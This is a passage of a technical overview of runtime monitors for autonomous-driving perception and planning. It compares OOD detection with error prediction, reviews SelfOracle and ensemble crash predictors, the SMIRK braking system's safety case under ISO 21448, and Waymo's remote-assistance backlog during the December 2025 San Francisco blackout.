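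### Unfamiliar or unsafe

Guérin and colleagues want monitors to look for a network's errors instead of unfamiliar inputs. They tested how much a perfect OOD detector would help by flagging exactly those test images they knew were unfamiliar. They used 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two networks, for 54 combinations. The images were ordinary photographs and house numbers, not road scenes.

When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, every alarm was justified because the network could not give a correct answer. In most of these tests, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all on familiar images. It did worse with altered images of known classes, where it also rejected many correct predictions. One network's accuracy fell from 94% on normal photographs to 80% on moderately brightened ones and 38% on extremely bright ones. A detector that flagged all the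 moderately brightened images would reject a correct prediction four times out of five.

The share of missed errors would be much larger on a road, where new objects are rare. Suppose a network makes a mistake in 1% of familiar frames and one frame in 100,000 contains an unknown object. There are then about 1,000 familiar frames with errors for each frame with an unknown object, and a perfect OOD detector would flag none of these errors. Many would be harmless, such as a few wrong pixels on a distant bush, but others could be missed pedestrians.

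Zimmermann and colleagues trained a monitor to predict when a detector misses people. In familiar kinds of images, the detector found a share of people 20 percentage points higher when it used only the images the monitor accepted. Three standard OOD scores raised the share by about one point. The monitor's advantage nearly disappeared in unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches, paintings and bad weather. There, the detector found on average 34.2% of people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 32.8% in those accepted using nearest-neighbour distance. Learning from past errors seems to help most when new errors resemble them.

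The two goals are therefore complementary. An error predictor can warn of a pedestrian missed in good light, and an OOD detector may warn of something for which no examples of errors exist. Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar images in tests of error prediction. They also improved monitors that learn the limits of normal data by leaving out training images that the network misclassifies. For one monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% without noticeably increasing false alarms.

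Counting every wrong output as an error is too strict for segmentation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* instead uses acceptable accuracy on an input as the criterion. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates perception monitors by how much safety they add and how much they reduce availability, which depends on how often they interrupt a system that was working properly. It assumes that a separate monitor detects when the car leaves its ODD.

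### Predicting crashes in a simulator

A perception error does not always lead to a crash, so some researchers predict the crash itself. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) presents SelfOracle, a monitor for networks that steer by camera. An autoencoder reconstructs each image, and SelfOracle averages the reconstruction error over recent frames so that a single odd frame does not trigger an alarm.

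The threshold comes from a false-alarm rate $\varepsilon$ that the developers are willing to accept. They record reconstruction errors during normal driving, fit a gamma distribution to them and choose

$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon),$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of normal errors up to $x$. In one example, the fitted distribution has a mean of 0.038. Accepting 5% false alarms gives a threshold of about 0.056, and accepting 1% gives about 0.065. This requires no examples of crashes, but it controls false alarms only under conditions like those of the normal recordings.

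Stocco and Calzana tested three steering networks on three simulated tracks, in sunshine and in darkness, rain, snow or fog that gradually strengthened and weakened. A warning counted only if it came at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. With $\varepsilon$ set to 5%, the best version of SelfOracle predicted 77% of these events and raised false alarms in 4.6% of the three-second windows of normal driving, which would be about 55 an hour. The paper's summary gives a false-alarm rate of 1% for this result, but its detailed results do not support that figure. With $\varepsilon$ set to 1%, SelfOracle predicted 56% of the events, and false alarms fell to 0.2% of normal windows, or about two an hour.

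In the altered weather, only 28% of alarms at the 5% setting preceded a crash or a departure from the road. Unfamiliar images triggered the other alarms, but no accident followed in the period that the alarm was meant to predict. Some of these alarms may still have been useful, since a car can come close to the edge of the road without crossing it.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares SelfOracle with ThirdEye, which examines the parts of the image that influence the steering, and with ensembles of steering networks. The comparison uses recordings of 265 failures from the same simulator. Some failures occurred in unfamiliar conditions, with extreme or milder bad weather, and others in sunshine with deliberately faulty steering networks. The table shows the share of failures predicted, averaged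 over warning times of one, two and three seconds, and, across all conditions, the share of alarms that were right.

| Monitor | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Faulty network in sunshine | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95% | 84% | 57% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 94% | 75% | 95% | 24% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% | 92% | 95% | 79% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 90% | 93% | 96% |

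SelfOracle does worst when the surroundings are familiar and the fault lies in the steering network, as expected of a monitor that receives only the images. The ensembles do much better, but the reason is unclear. Grewal and colleagues built them from newly trained networks without the fault. Their predictions may have diverged because the car was drifting off course and had an unusual view of the road, not because they detected the fault in the steering network.

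In milder weather, the ensemble of 50 predicted every failure one or two seconds ahead, but only 70% of them three seconds ahead. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in which three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at the simulated speed of 48 km/h. The ensembles were fast: ten networks needed less than 5 milliseconds per image and fifty needed 17.7, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. However, these steering networks are very small, and an ensemble of large perception networks would be much slower.

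Monitors for more complex driving software do not necessarily need access to its internal features. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* tested monitors that predict large errors in a lane-mapping network and in the planner VAD. For the lane-mapping network, a monitor using internal features had an AUROC of 78.0%, while one using only the network's outputs reached 82.5%. For the planner, a monitor using internal features reached 86.8%, while one using the planned path, the driving command and data on the car's own motion reached 92.4%. A company that buys a closed driving system might therefore still be able to monitor it well.

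A newer approach limits missed dangers instead of false alarms. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a vision-language model the front camera image with the planned path drawn on it. A path is unsafe if following it would lead to a collision within a set number of steps. The developers choose the highest acceptable probability $\alpha$ of missing an unsafe path. The monitor can output "safe", "unsafe" or both, which indicates uncertainty.

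Conformal methods adjust the threshold using examples with known outcomes, because the model's own probabilities may be overconfident. In the basic version, developers with 199 unsafe examples and an $\alpha$ of 5% would sort the examples by danger score and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. A new unsafe path from the same distribution then has at most a 10 in 200 chance of scoring below the threshold. This guarantee requires the new path to come from the same distribution, so it is weakest in the unfamiliar scenes that concern OOD detection. It also does not limit false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every path would meet the guarantee but be useless.

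### ISO 21448 and unknown scenarios

A safety standard can require developers to deal with unknown situations without prescribing a particular detector. ISO 26262 covers hazards in cars caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, such as when perception is not good enough for a situation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises the ISO 21448 process and applies it to a complete system. At the time, ISO 21448 and ISO 8800, a standard on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, were still in development.

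Under ISO 21448, developers analyse what could trigger hazardous behaviour and test the system in the hazardous scenarios they know. They then search for unknown hazardous scenarios, add any they find to the known ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet others. If the remaining risk is too high, they modify the system and repeat the process. The standard lets them choose how to collect the evidence. A run-time detector is one possible modification, and they must show that it reduces the overall risk.

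### SMIRK

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. Borg and colleagues published it with a full safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Its ODD is deliberately limited to a country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

SMIRK starts its checks when the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds. An object detector then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder reconstructs that part of the image, and a reconstruction error above 0.004 marks the object as unfamiliar. Rules also reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK brakes with full force only if the object passes all these checks.

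An OOD alarm in SMIRK prevents braking, a choice that follows from the hazard analysis. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but the driver can do almost nothing if SMIRK brakes suddenly for no reason. The design assumes that other systems in the car handle animals and other obstacles. In a driverless car, the same alarm might have to trigger braking instead.

Borg and colleagues turned the two hazards into measurable requirements. Within 80 metres, SMIRK must recognise pedestrians with 93% accuracy and produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images. Within 50 metres, it may miss at most 7% of pedestrians. It must process at least 10 images a second. In 99% of five-image sequences, it must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image, because several misses in a row are more dangerous than the same number spread over a drive.

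SMIRK's autoencoder at first received the whole image. This worked for nightfall and heavy fog but not for single objects, because the background dominated the reconstruction error. Giving it only the area around the detected object solved this. The autoencoder was still unreliable at close range, so SMIRK does not use its output for objects less than 10 metres away.

A separate team tested the system on 158,066 images with objects within 80 metres. The pedestrians were a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training images. The unfamiliar objects were cubes and pyramids.

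| Within 80 metres | Without OOD detection | With OOD detection |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| False detections per image (limit 0.1%) | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with at least two misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK met the limit on false detections only with the OOD detector, which rejected every cube and pyramid. But the detector also removed about nine correct detections of pedestrians for each false detection. Borg and colleagues accept the 2.3% in the last row because they compare it with a limit of 3%. The requirement as they first state it allows only 1%, and SMIRK meets that limit only without the OOD detector.

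Most of the additional misses were of the construction worker, who accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 correct detections that the OOD detector removed. The child accounted for 203 and the woman for 13. The training images showed only people in casual or business clothes, which is probably why the autoencoder flagged the worker so often. The alarm was consistent with the definition of covariate shift, but the object detector had already recognised him correctly. SMIRK also keeps treating an object as unfamiliar after rejecting it once, so one wrong alarm can prevent braking even if every later image is clear.

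In driving tests, the complete SMIRK system braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with simple shapes, and it passed the tests again when the team varied all speeds and distances by up to 10%. It processed each image in at most 52 milliseconds. Thirty-eight scenarios are too few to reveal errors as rare as those that matter on real roads, where unfamiliar objects are also more varied than cubes, cones and spheres.

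### Many requests at once

A remote operator can help with situations that no developer anticipated, but only if few cars need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), the outage affected up to 130,000 customers, and videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

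Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation before proceeding. The outage caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers on already congested streets. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

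Suppose five operators can each answer one request a minute, or 300 an hour in total. On a normal day, 1,000 cars each send one request every ten hours, which makes 100 requests an hour, and the operators are idle most of the time. If a blackout raises this to 600 an hour, 150 requests are waiting after half an hour, and a car that sends a request then waits 30 minutes for an answer. This delay could not be predicted from the average number of requests per car on ordinary days. The requests, like successive video frames, are not independent, because one cause affects many cars.

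Waymo temporarily paused its service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began sending all its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross intersections with dark traffic lights more decisively. Fewer requests for confirmation should mean shorter queues, but proceeding without it also removes a check on the cars' mistakes.

Faster answers alone might not have cleared the streets. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote-help system treats each car as a separate case. A car that stops because it is uncertain may be safe on its own but still block the next car and emergency vehicles.
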